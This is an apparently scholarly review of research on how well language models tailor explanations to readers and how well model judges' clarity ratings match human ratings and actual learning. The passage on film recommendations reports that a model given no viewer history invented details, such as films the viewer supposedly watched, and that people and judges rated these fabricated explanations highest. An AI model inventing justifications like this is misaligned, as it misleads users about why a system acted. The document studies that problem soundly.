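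A model that writes within a reader's limits under one prompt may not do so under another that means the same thing. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description. A combination of such changes took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points, while four of the proprietary models stayed at 1 or below.

Giving the model only what the character could observe worked best, reducing the leak from 61 points to zero across the open-weight models. Like rating an explanation in a new conversation, this removes information from the prompt but not what the model learned in training. So the writing skill matters more for explanations than it does in a game. A model's accurate description of its reader is also poor evidence that the text will suit that reader.

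### Writing for a named audience

The direct test is to name an audience and see what the model writes. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had GPT-4 answer for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, people read the explanations without knowing the intended level and said which level each one suited. The majority choice matched the intended level 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It matched 79 per cent of the time for explanations that the researchers had picked from the web for 40 of the questions.

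The raters judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at a high-school level, whatever level the prompt had asked for. Explanations for higher levels were longer and used more uncommon words, but they didn't differ enough from the others. On Flesch's reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the three versions averaged 54, 46 and 35, which fall between high school and college on the scale's usual bands.

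In a second experiment, people said whether each explanation introduced a concept new to them and whether it connected to something they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's explanations were about 20 per cent less informative than the hand-picked ones, and the problem was worst for people with graduate degrees. Physicists found a suitable graduate-level explanation for only 19 per cent of the questions.

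Both experiments rely on impressions, and the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. The comparison also favors the humans, because the researchers could choose from anything on the web and knew exactly which three levels they were choosing for. Still, good teachers also choose texts for a known audience, and the gap is wide.

Newer models control their wording better, but not fully. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) had models write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. It measured jargon as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar English words. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, jargon rose at every step for 46 per cent of the questions, compared with less than 1 per cent expected if the five versions were in random order. Most of the failures came at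 the last step, from postdoctoral to senior researcher, where jargon rose only 55 per cent of the time. It isn't obvious that a human writer would know what to change between those two levels either.

Because a fixed word list treats all readers alike, this test shows how well models can use more or less jargon on request, not whether they can predict which words a particular reader knows. A small user study by Panigrahi and August gives some reason to doubt that they can. Sixteen people, mostly researchers, used a chatbot to explore topics they knew little about. Thirteen found the level of its ordinary answers inconsistent, with too much or too little jargon or detail, and seven ended up telling it what level they wanted.

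Without such instructions, models tend to write densely. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected more than 35,000 one- or two-sentence summaries that researchers had written of other scientists' papers, and had five open-weight models summarise the same abstracts. On all seven readability formulas, every model's summaries scored as harder than the researchers' summaries and the abstracts, with one narrow exception (Llama 4 compared with the abstracts on the Dale-Chall formula). On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, the researchers' summaries averaged grade 15, the abstracts 16, and the models' summaries between 18 and 24.

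Long sentences explain much of this difference. The researchers averaged about 22 words per sentence, and gpt-oss, the hardest to read of the five models, averaged about 38. The readability formula adds 0.39 grades for each extra word per sentence, so those 16 words account for about 6 of the 8.5 grades between them. Such formulas are poor guides to how easily people read, and Lyu and Ke didn't test any readers. They also didn't ask the models to write for laypeople, so the scores describe how the models summarize a paper when they aren't told who will read the summary.

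## Comparisons of model ratings and human ratings of clarity

The simplest way to test a model judge is to compare its ratings with people's ratings of the same texts. Model judges do best on this test when the texts differ widely in difficulty and the judges are compared with a readability formula.

### Judges against readability formulas

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared model and human ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Experts wrote some of the summaries and GPT-3 wrote the rest. People had rated them from 1 to 5 for reading ease. The ratings from five open-weight models had Pearson correlations of 0.45 to 0.56 with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.16 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade and 0.37 for the best of eight readability formulas.

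The formulas may have done worse because none of them rates a text as easier when it explains a difficult term. For example, most formulas put a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome at college level or harder, but people gave it 4.05 out of 5. The summary explains the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease".

These correlations come from the best of three prompts, so they slightly overstate how well the judges agree with human ratings. With 60 summaries, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.71.

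*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on five sets of English texts, asking for the score in three ways. The table shows the absolute value of Kendall's tau for the best of the three and for the best formula or simple count (such as the number of difficult words).

| Texts | Number | What the labels record | Best judge | Best formula or count |
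|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 180 | Level an expert writer aimed at | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Literary and factual excerpts | 1,000 | Annotators' choices between pairs | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 897 | Education level that raters assigned | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Hand-picked answers to "why" questions | 117 | Education level | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| School science lessons | 2,295 | School grade of the intended pupils | 0.61 | 0.48 |

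The judge outperformed the formulas on every set, but the labels in two of the five sets record the text's intended audience, not opinions about clarity. The 0.73 comes from web explanations that *ELI-Why* picked for three education levels. The formulas also had their best result on that set, so those texts are probably easy for any method to rank. Both studies also draw on the same 2024 collection of science summaries.

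In the same comparison, Belem and colleagues included two small models that another team had trained to rate text. One rates how much expertise a text demands, and its correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. The other rates readability, including clarity and coherence, and its correlations stayed between -0.17 and 0.17. Belem and colleagues guess that the second model put nearly all the texts in the same class because they were clear and grammatical. If that is right, most of the judge's success in the table comes from recognising a text's level. The table gives little evidence about whether the judge could help someone choose the clearer of two explanations for the same beginner.

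### Explanations are harder to judge

Early results for explanations were encouraging. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) asked trained graduate students to rate 300 human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. The explanations covered logical inferences, fact-checks and why posts were hateful. GPT-3.5's ratings had Pearson correlations of 0.64 to 0.89 with the students' ratings. They cost $2, while the students' ratings cost $450.

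Model and human ratings correlated more weakly for clarity than for informativeness, and more weakly for explanations of hateful posts than for the other two kinds of explanation. Many of the human scores for the hateful posts fell between 4 and 7, so there were few large differences to rank. GPT-3.5 did better when it only had to separate low from high quality, but a high score on that task can be misleading. For the clarity of the hate-speech explanations, its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 out of 1, but this was 0.01 below the study's baseline.

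Four studies from 2026 look at explanations that machines produced, and the agreement between model and human ratings is worse or harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang team behind the exam studies) examines whether quantization worsens a model's explanations of its own answers. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from 12 versions of the model Qwen2.5 for trustworthiness and for coherence, which the instructions defined partly as being "sensible and clear". Three judges rated the same material.

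No judge's ratings correlated significantly with people's ratings. The highest correlations were 0.498 for coherence (p = 0.100) and 0.507 for trustworthiness (p = 0.093). Wang and colleagues conclude that judges can't replace people in this setting, but the study had too little data to show this. Each correlation is computed from only 12 averages, one per version of the model, so it would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for the coherence correlation runs from −0.11 to 0.83.

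The data also provide little evidence that the judge's ratings track people's. People and the best judge gave their lowest coherence scores to the same version of the model, and without that version, the correlation recomputed from the published averages is only about 0.17. The study also tested counterfactual examples, in which a model explains an answer by showing a small edit to the question that would change it. The correlations for these were weak or negative.

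Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, studied explanations of why a piece of software had failed a test. Twelve people with a background in software engineering and three model judges marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. On clarity, the people gave a pass 78 per cent of the time, and the model judges 93 per cent on average. On brevity, the figures were 58 and 90 per cent. The gap on brevity is too large to be explained by sample size alone, although 12 programmers don't represent readers in general.

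Porbeck and colleagues are too generous in calling the model judges a reliable proxy for human verdicts on clarity, actionability and identifying the problem. The judges agreed with individual human verdicts on these criteria 74 to 88 per cent of the time. But people passed 78 per cent of the explanations on clarity, so passing every explanation would match their verdicts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the judges. The judges' average was below this baseline on all four criteria, and only one of the 12 combinations of judge and criterion beat it, by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy is not a sensitive measure when most explanations pass, so the judges may still have some ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, but these figures don't demonstrate it.

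The largest of the four studies concerns film recommendations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss 120b explained why a system had recommended a film to a particular viewer. The researchers varied what the prompt told the model about the viewer and the system. Then 216 people rated 100 of the explanations on six statements, including that the explanation helped them understand why they saw the recommendation. Fourteen LLM judges rated the explanations on the same statements. Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings agreed most closely with the human ratings, with a moderate correlation (tau = 0.41). That correlation covers all six statements together, including one about whether the film itself was any good.

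*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher correlation, a rho of 0.69 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people. The explanations described why a machine-learning model had predicted that a telephone customer would or wouldn't cancel. But the 0.69 pools ratings of only four explanations on eight qualities, or 32 points. If people and GPT-5.4 both give higher scores for clarity than for actionability, the pooled correlation goes up even when they disagree about which explanation is clearer. Rho was 0.39 for clarity alone and −0.89 for actionability. Two random orderings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so neither figure means much, and the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 can recognise a clear explanation.

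### Where the disagreement comes from

One problem is that judges give nearly everything a high score. In the quantization study, people's average coherence scores for the 12 versions ranged from 2.5 to 3.7. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave seven of those versions a perfect average of 5.00, while people's averages for the same seven ranged from 2.6 to 3.7. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. When Belem and colleagues let their judge rate the school science lessons with any number from 0 to 100, 81 per cent of its scores were one of three values.

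Bunching does more harm than a constant bias, because texts with the same score have no order, and no later correction can recover one.

Judges also vary less than people do. In the software study, all 12 people agreed on the clarity of only 4 of the 24 explanations, and they never all agreed on brevity. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok, asked 12 times about each explanation, gave the same verdict on clarity every time for 22 of the 24. Asking one judge repeatedly therefore gives a precise estimate of that judge's opinion but little information about how much readers differ. Using several judges helps less than it might, as with exam difficulty, because judges agree with each other more than with people. In the film study, the average tau between pairs of judges was 0.66, while the best judge's tau with people was 0.41.

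The usual complaint about judges is that they reward length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested this relative to people, which turns out to matter. They assume that each response has a hidden human appeal Zₕ, and that the judge's hidden score is

Zⱼ = β × Zₕ + γ × X

Here X is a feature of the response, such as its length, and β and γ are numbers they estimate from the ratings. If γ for length is zero, length affects the judge's scores as it affects people's ratings. If it is negative, the judge scores long responses lower than their appeal to people would predict. For all six judges, γ for length was negative, both on 2,780 responses to set tasks and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers.

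So these judges favoured shorter answers than people did, though they may still prefer long answers to short ones. In the film study, word count had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judges' ratings and 0.46 with people's, so both sets of ratings rose with length to a similar degree. Correcting the judges' ratings for length could therefore make them agree less with people's. However, Maia Polo and colleagues studied overall quality and preference, and the comparison may depend on what raters are asked. When the software study asked specifically about brevity, people were much stricter than the judges.

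A model's clarity ratings can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to rate explanations as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge. The choice of role accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in clarity scores, and the method that produced the explanation for about 11 per cent. Some of the variation between roles is desirable, since an explanation that is clear to a developer may confuse an end user. But the researchers averaged over the roles when they compared the model's ratings with people's, so the comparison doesn't test whether the model's "end user" scores resemble those of actual end users.

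The form of the answer also affects the results, but neither form was consistently better. On the school science lessons, the Llama judge reached a tau of 0.60 when it chose one of three education levels and 0.52 when it gave a number from 0 to 100. On the literary and factual excerpts, it reached 0.50 with levels and 0.59 with numbers. Nobody could have known beforehand which form to use without human ratings to check against.

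A modest number of human ratings helps. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their model to between 20 and 320 human-rated examples, and the corrected judges matched people better and gave more realistic probabilities. Most of the gain came from the version without length or any other feature. That version, which sets γ to zero, only stretches and shifts the judge's scale, so it corrects how high the scores are without changing the order of the responses.

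### When the judge wrote the text

A model that assesses its own explanations may also be partial to its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in a 2024 paper, cited by Wardatzky and colleagues, that models recognise and favour their own text.

One proposed mechanism needs no self-recognition. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text of n tokens:

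perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(token given the tokens before it))

If a model typically gives each token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so it tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. If judges score familiar, predictable text higher whoever wrote it, then a model will give higher scores to its own text and to text by models with similar training.

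Clarity ratings seem especially prone to a bias toward low-perplexity text, because people read predictable words faster. But perplexity measures how well the judge model can predict the text, and the reader may find the same text much harder to predict. In the explanation of the medical test, a model trained on thousands of statistics textbooks can easily predict "posterior odds" after "prior odds" and "likelihood ratio", but the patient would not expect the phrase at all. A judge that rewarded low perplexity would therefore make the same mistake as an expert with the curse of knowledge, and overestimate how clear the explanation is to the patient.

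To show that a model favors its own explanations when rating clarity, an experiment needs at least two models that each write explanations and rate both sets, and people must rate both sets too. Suppose model A rates its own explanations a point higher than model B does. A may favor its own writing, or it may be a lenient rater. If A also rates B's explanations a point higher than B does, A is lenient. A shows self-preference only if the gap is larger for its own explanations, and the human ratings show whether those explanations were clear enough to justify the difference.

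The software study has half of this design. GPT-5-mini wrote all 24 explanations and was also one of the three judges. On clarity, it passed 88 per cent of its own explanations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 94 per cent and Grok 98 per cent. On brevity, GPT-5-mini passed 84 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.2 88 per cent and Grok 99 per cent. GPT-5-mini was the strictest of the three on both criteria but still more lenient than people, who passed 78 per cent on clarity and 58 per cent on brevity. This gives no sign of self-preference, but without explanations by another writer we can't tell whether GPT-5-mini would rate those just as strictly. The film study has the same limitation, since one model wrote all of its explanations.

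GPT-5-mini's ratings of its own explanations are also inconsistent. In the main experiment of the same paper, it scored its explanations for all 12 bugs, with the same kind of input, and they averaged 1.4 points out of 6. In the comparison with people, which covered eight of those bugs, its ratings averaged about 3.5 points on four of the six criteria alone. Even if its explanations for the other four bugs had scored zero, the average for all 12 should have been above 2.3. Something other than the explanations must have changed between the two rounds of scoring, and it affected the result more than any plausible self-preference would.

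The two studies thus provide evidence of self-preference for models' text in general, but neither establishes it for clarity. The one direct comparison is slight evidence against it.

### The limit set by human disagreement

When people disagree about how clear an explanation is, even a perfect judge can't agree with all of them. A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 between a judge's ratings and theirs can therefore be better than it sounds, because the highest achievable correlation may be below 1.

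Suppose that two readers' clarity ratings of the same explanations correlate at 0.25. Treat each rating as the explanation's true clarity plus random error, and imagine a judge that knows the true clarity exactly. Its correlation with one reader's ratings is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. Averaging over more readers cancels some of the error. If R is the correlation between two single readers, the reliability of an average over k readers is

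reliability = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

and the highest correlation that any judge can be expected to reach is the square root of that. With four readers the reliability is 0.57 and the limit is 0.76. With 16 readers the limit is 0.92. So the same perfect judge would score 0.50, 0.76 or 0.92, depending only on how many people the researchers recruited.

Rater agreement in real studies spans this whole range. Huang and colleagues first hired crowd workers, whose Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.14. They then switched to the trained students, who reached 0.72. If we treat alpha as a rough stand-in for R, the highest correlation a model could reach with the average of three raters is about 0.57 for the crowd workers and 0.94 for the students, so GPT-3.5's high correlations would have been impossible with the crowd workers. However,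 the students' training included examples of low, moderate and high quality, so some of their agreement may come from learning the researchers' standard. The untrained workers could be a better guide to what ordinary readers think, even though they agreed with each other less.

Participants in the film study agreed little in their ratings (alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11). With about 17 people rating each explanation, this limits an ordinary correlation between a judge's ratings and theirs to roughly 0.66 to 0.83. When pairs of participants ranked the explanations, their average tau was between 0.08 and 0.24, depending on the group. The best judge's 0.41 looks better in comparison. Rater disagreement is less of a problem in the quantization study, where raters agreed fairly well on the explanations (alpha was 0.71). The likelier problems there are the 12 data points and the small differences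 between the versions.

This arithmetic assumes that disagreement between raters is error. Much of the disagreement about explanations may be real, because a text can be clear to a reader who has seen the concepts before and unclear to one who hasn't. If so, the average rating doesn't describe any particular reader, and a judge that matched it perfectly could still be wrong about most readers. Disagreement among people also can't explain a judge's scores being too high on average, because random errors cancel out in an average.

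### Reading time as a second standard

In their eye-tracking study, Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that frontier models' judgments also predicted reading time poorly, both when people read normally and when they were looking for the answer to a question. The predictions were no better for native than for non-native speakers, or for whole paragraphs than for single sentences.

A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the good correlations on science summaries and school lessons. Those collections mix topics and levels, so a model can raise its correlation by recognizing that a text on nanotechnology is harder than one for seven-year-olds. The eye-tracking study compares two wordings of the same paragraph, as a writer does when choosing between two drafts of one explanation.

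Even skilled simplification has a limited effect on reading speed. The teachers' simpler versions made reading significantly faster for 42 per cent of the native speakers and 69 per cent of the non-native speakers. As with the reliability problem, a judge would struggle to predict an effect that is too small to measure in many individual readers.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to text written by models. The researchers had a language model rewrite 496 articles written by people and told it to keep the information but change the wording as it liked. The rewrites were shorter and took slightly less time to read in total, but more time per word. They used longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, although each word was also easier to predict from its context, which should speed readers up.

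All of these times are predictions, because nobody tracked readers' eyes on the rewrites. Cekini and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa-RT, on eye-tracking records and used it to estimate the reading time of every word. The records came mainly from the native speakers in the same Guardian data and from people reading an Agatha Christie novel, with some from encyclopedia-style texts. RoBERTa-RT can apply what it learned about long and rare words to a model's prose. But people wrote all of the texts it was trained on, so if readers respond to a model's prose in some new way, for example by skimming phrases they have seen many times before, its predictions can't reflect that. The result is a reasonable hypothesis to test with an eye-tracking experiment.

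### Agreement on text that only seems clear

A judge that matched human ratings as closely as possible would have learned to predict people's impressions of clarity. The film study gives an example of how far these impressions can differ from actual understanding.

In one condition, gpt-oss received the film's title but no information about the viewer's history or how the system had chosen the film. The prompt said that the viewer was a layperson and that the explanation should make the system more transparent. Lacking this information, the model invented details, such as films the viewer had supposedly watched or a genre they supposedly liked. People gave these explanations the highest average rating of the five kinds they saw, 3.63 out of 5, and the judges rated them second highest, at 3.55. Both groups gave the lowest ratings to the explanations that stated the system's actual reason for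 the recommendation, with 3.12 from people and 2.61 from the judges.

Length may account for part of this, because the accurate explanations were usually a single sentence. Both people and judges gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read by Flesch's formula. The participants were also rating recommendations meant for somebody else, so they had little chance to notice an invented favourite film, as a real viewer might.

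If a model judge and human raters both prefer invented explanations, their ratings correlate more strongly and the judge looks better. The people who agreed most strongly that they now understood the film recommendation may have believed something false about it. One question about how the system had picked the film would have revealed this.

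## Learning experiments set against model ratings

If model judges can recognise a good explanation, people should learn more from the explanations that the judges rate highly. Almost no one has tested this. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They had models write and rate short lessons, then tested people who had studied them. They concluded that model ratings don't predict what people learn. Their experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than their summary suggests, though it may well be true.

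The title is a term that the British AI researcher Donald Michie introduced in 1988. It describes a system whose explanations of what it has learned make people better at the task than studying examples alone would.

### Finding the fault

Participants saw a diagram in which batteries feed a lightbulb through a network of gates. One gate is broken, so the bulb is off. A participant can connect extra power at any of several labelled cables. If the bulb comes on, the broken gate is before that cable; otherwise, it is elsewhere. Participants had to choose the first test so that they could find the fault in as few tests as possible, whatever the result.

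The best first test splits the suspects evenly. If p is the share of suspect gates in the smaller of the two groups, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, a two-and-six split gives 0.81, and a one-and-seven split gives 0.54. Ai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best test available in each problem earned 1 and a useless one earned 0. This gives credit for partial insight, which a right-or-wrong mark would not. But someone who picks the two-and-six split loses only about a fifth of the marks, so people who half grasped the rule can score nearly as well as those who fully grasped it.

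The same strategy works for finding a clog in a network of water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. Participants were also given both of these tasks without any lessons on them, so the experiment tested whether they could apply the strategy to new problems.

### Models as writers and judges

The lessons came from five short logic programs that a system called Hopper learned from example circuits. Together, the programs pick the best test. Two coding models translated them into plain English, and then DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined the translations into a lesson. The prompt specified a clear and concise explanation without jargon, and a new name for each relevant program.

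Three models scored the lessons from 1 to 10. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated their own and each other's lessons, while o3-mini only judged. Each judge received the task, the writer's instructions and a reference answer by a human expert. The prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but not how much a reader would learn.

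The judges sometimes gave high marks to wrong explanations even when they had the right answer. In one case, DeepSeek R1 advised readers to count the gates before and after each test point along a single path, which fails when the circuit branches. DeepSeek R1 gave its own explanation an 8, Claude gave it a 6 and o3-mini gave it a 9. Since o3-mini had written none of the explanations, self-preference can't fully explain the high marks here.

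The judges did not choose what participants read, either. Ai and colleagues reviewed the top-scoring quarter of the explanations by hand and picked one for each of three lessons, prioritising correctness over score. Only the first lesson used the explanation the judges had scored highest. For the second, the team rejected other high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The trial therefore tested model-written explanations that people had filtered, and the ones the judges scored highest might have done worse.

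### What people learned

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took more than two minutes per problem on average. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned alone, 62 read the model's lessons and 42 read short lessons by experts. Everyone practised on the same material and got visual feedback, which included extra highlighting for the two groups that had lessons. Everyone then solved 15 problems, five in each domain.

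The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups in circuits (p = .32), water pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41). The experts' lessons didn't reliably help either. With groups this small, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the model's lessons and learning alone only if the difference is about 0.57 standard deviations or more. A benefit half that size would matter in a classroom, but the experiment would probably not have detected it.

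In an exploratory analysis, Ai and colleagues split participants by how well they did on their first problem. Among the 56 who started well, those with expert lessons outscored those who learned alone by 1.08 standard deviations on the circuit problems, and readers of the model's lessons by 0.97. Readers of the model's lessons did no better than people who had learned alone (p = .75).

An effect of one standard deviation is very large for a few short paragraphs, and there are reasons to doubt it. If the good starters were spread evenly across the three conditions, only about 16 had read the expert lessons. The "first problem" also seems to come after the lessons. If so, the lessons could have influenced who counted as a good starter, and random assignment no longer ensures that the groups being compared are alike. Ai and colleagues found that the three conditions were similarly represented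 among good and poor starters, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

In the other two domains, the advantage appeared only after further splits. It appeared for lists among good starters who read slowly, and for water pipes among good starters who read quickly, though only on the hard problems. With so many ways to divide 144 people, some splits will show a difference by luck. The expert lessons may really have helped able learners, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with that prediction registered in advance.

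### A long lesson and a short one

Ai and colleagues blame the complexity of the model's lessons. They think the lessons took more effort to absorb than the task justified, and that the judges' criteria didn't penalise this. The third lesson best supports this explanation. In the experts' 38-word version, the reader works out how many gates fall into each group for each possible test, then chooses the test whose smaller group is largest.

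Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 320 words to make the same point. Its lesson introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". These tool-like names refer to steps that readers must carry out in their heads, and the Evaluator and Finder steps are almost the same. The rule itself appears in brackets, nearly two-thirds of the way through. Some of this is due to the prompt, which included a request for the new names. The gap in length is smaller elsewhere, with about 150 words against 90 in the first lesson.

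The judges' instructions fit the complexity account only partly. They included criteria favoring depth and detail, but also the request for a concise explanation, so the judges had grounds to mark down a long one. Other evidence suggests that models rate detail more highly than learners do. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of six models with those of 321 Japanese high-school pupils who had received feedback on biology questions. The models overrated feedback that was highly detailed or full of symbols. However, the study measured what pupils thought of the feedback, not what they learned from it.

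The lessons differed in content as well as length, and one of DeepSeek R1's lessons appears to be wrong. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and a participant connects power just after gate 1. If the bulb comes on, gate 1 is broken and the other two are fine. But according to DeepSeek R1's lesson on dividing the gates, a gate with power from the test point and from other sources "could still be faulty", which would mean gate 3 could still be the broken one. Anyone who followed this would miscount the groups on branching circuits and might choose a worse test.

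Ai and colleagues describe that lesson as a correct account of the strategy, and the judges had put it in their top quarter. Some readers may have gained nothing from the model's lessons because one of the lessons misled them. This can't explain the results for lists, which have no branches, so length may still have played a part. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to correct the model's lessons, cut copies of them to the length of the experts' lessons, and compare the long and short versions.

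### No ratings for the expert lessons

The judges used the expert lessons as reference answers, so they never scored them. We therefore don't know whether the judges would have preferred the model's lessons to the expert lessons, which may have taught able learners more.

The finding that judges clearly preferred models' new explanations to hand-written ones comes from two other tasks, a game equivalent to noughts and crosses and a sorting puzzle. The hand-written explanations were templates from earlier experiments, where people had learned from them alongside pictures. The judges apparently got only the words. "You select this territory and obtain 1 triplet" is a poor explanation for a reader who can't see the board, so the templates' low scores may have been fair. Nobody tested the models' explanations of these two tasks on people.

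None of the three tasks has both model ratings and learning results for two competing kinds of explanation. Without both, we can't calculate discrimination, and scores out of 10 couldn't reveal bias even if we had both. The trial does show that lessons can get high ratings from three models and still bring no measurable benefit over learning alone. All three models date from around early 2025, and newer models might have caught the mistake about gate 3.

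### Empty explanations that satisfied people

People's own ratings can fail to show a difference in learning too. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 Americans when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. People can claim from the age of 62, and monthly payments grow the longer they wait, up to 70. Participants practised on ten invented cases and saw the best claiming age after each one. A third got no explanation. Another third got a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds nothing (for example, that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run). The rest got an "actionable" one (for example, that this person will live long and should therefore claim later to get larger payments). Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

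| Explanation | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, people with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than people with placebic ones (p = .0025). Yet the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. The learning effect is less certain than the p-value alone would imply, because the actionable group was already about 0.4 years ahead during practice and no earlier test checked whether the groups started level. The actionable group may have gained that lead by learning fast, since the explanations began after the first case.

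Shymanski and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on satisfaction alone, but the satisfaction questions had little to do with clarity. Two of the three asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. Another set of questions asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases, which is much closer to a clarity rating. The actionable explanations scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on these questions, though the difference wasn't significant. People who gave higher scores also tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32.

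That correlation probably makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Participants saw their errors and earnings after each test case and rated the explanations afterwards, so anyone who had done well had reason to think the explanations had worked. A judge who rates an explanation before anyone has used it doesn't have that information. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves and didn't test a language model as a judge, though one might easily have spotted the empty explanations.

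People's confidence can also rise with little gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after seeing its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Ratings and results sometimes agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people answering questions from the American law school admission test got 72.5 per cent right with a model's explanations and 55.5 per cent with an expert's. They also rated the model's explanations highest for clarity. But they could see each explanation as they answered, so the experiment measured how much it helped with that question, not whether they could then solve another without help.

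### Ratings of teaching and a year of learning

The most direct comparison of model ratings with learning concerns human teachers. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools on seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Experts had already rated the same lessons from video. Each teacher also had a "value-added" score, which estimates how much more their pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. For each pair of lessons, Hardy and Kim checked whether the one a model rated higher came from the teacher with the higher value-added score, and they summarized the results as Kendall's tau.

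The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the experts' ratings, and they were often negatively related to pupils' gains. Models that agreed better with the experts were no better at picking out the teachers whose pupils learned most. Counting only the cases where three models agreed often made the relation to learning worse. Using models that reason at length before answering did not help either. If this holds for explanations as well, high ratings from several models are little evidence that people will understand a text.

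The comparison is harsh because a model reads part of one lesson, whereas the value-added score covers a whole year and reflects much that no transcript contains. Any rater, even an expert, would look weak against it. But this kind of noise pulls a correlation towards zero and wouldn't normally make it negative, so the models may well be giving high ratings to things that sound like good teaching but aren't. Hardy and Kim suggest fluency and signs of participation. Their models were also rating teaching in general, not just explanations, and a class that isn't listening may learn little from a good explanation.

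The wording of an explanation may have little effect on learning, in which case even an excellent judge would have little difference to detect. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared kinds of help from an AI tutor in an experiment with roughly 400 participants. Those whom the tutor questioned about their errors scored 9 percentage points higher on new problems than those who only read explanations, although the questioning led them to the right answer for only 64 per cent of their errors. Explanations tailored to the person's own error did no better than standard ones. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students liked an AI-supported version of a worked example but learned about as much from the ordinary version, and they mostly chose the ordinary one when free to pick.

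### A prediction that nobody has tested

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had a model write explanations and predict how well readers would do on a test about them, then checked those predictions against real readers' scores. Such an experiment would answer the question most directly.

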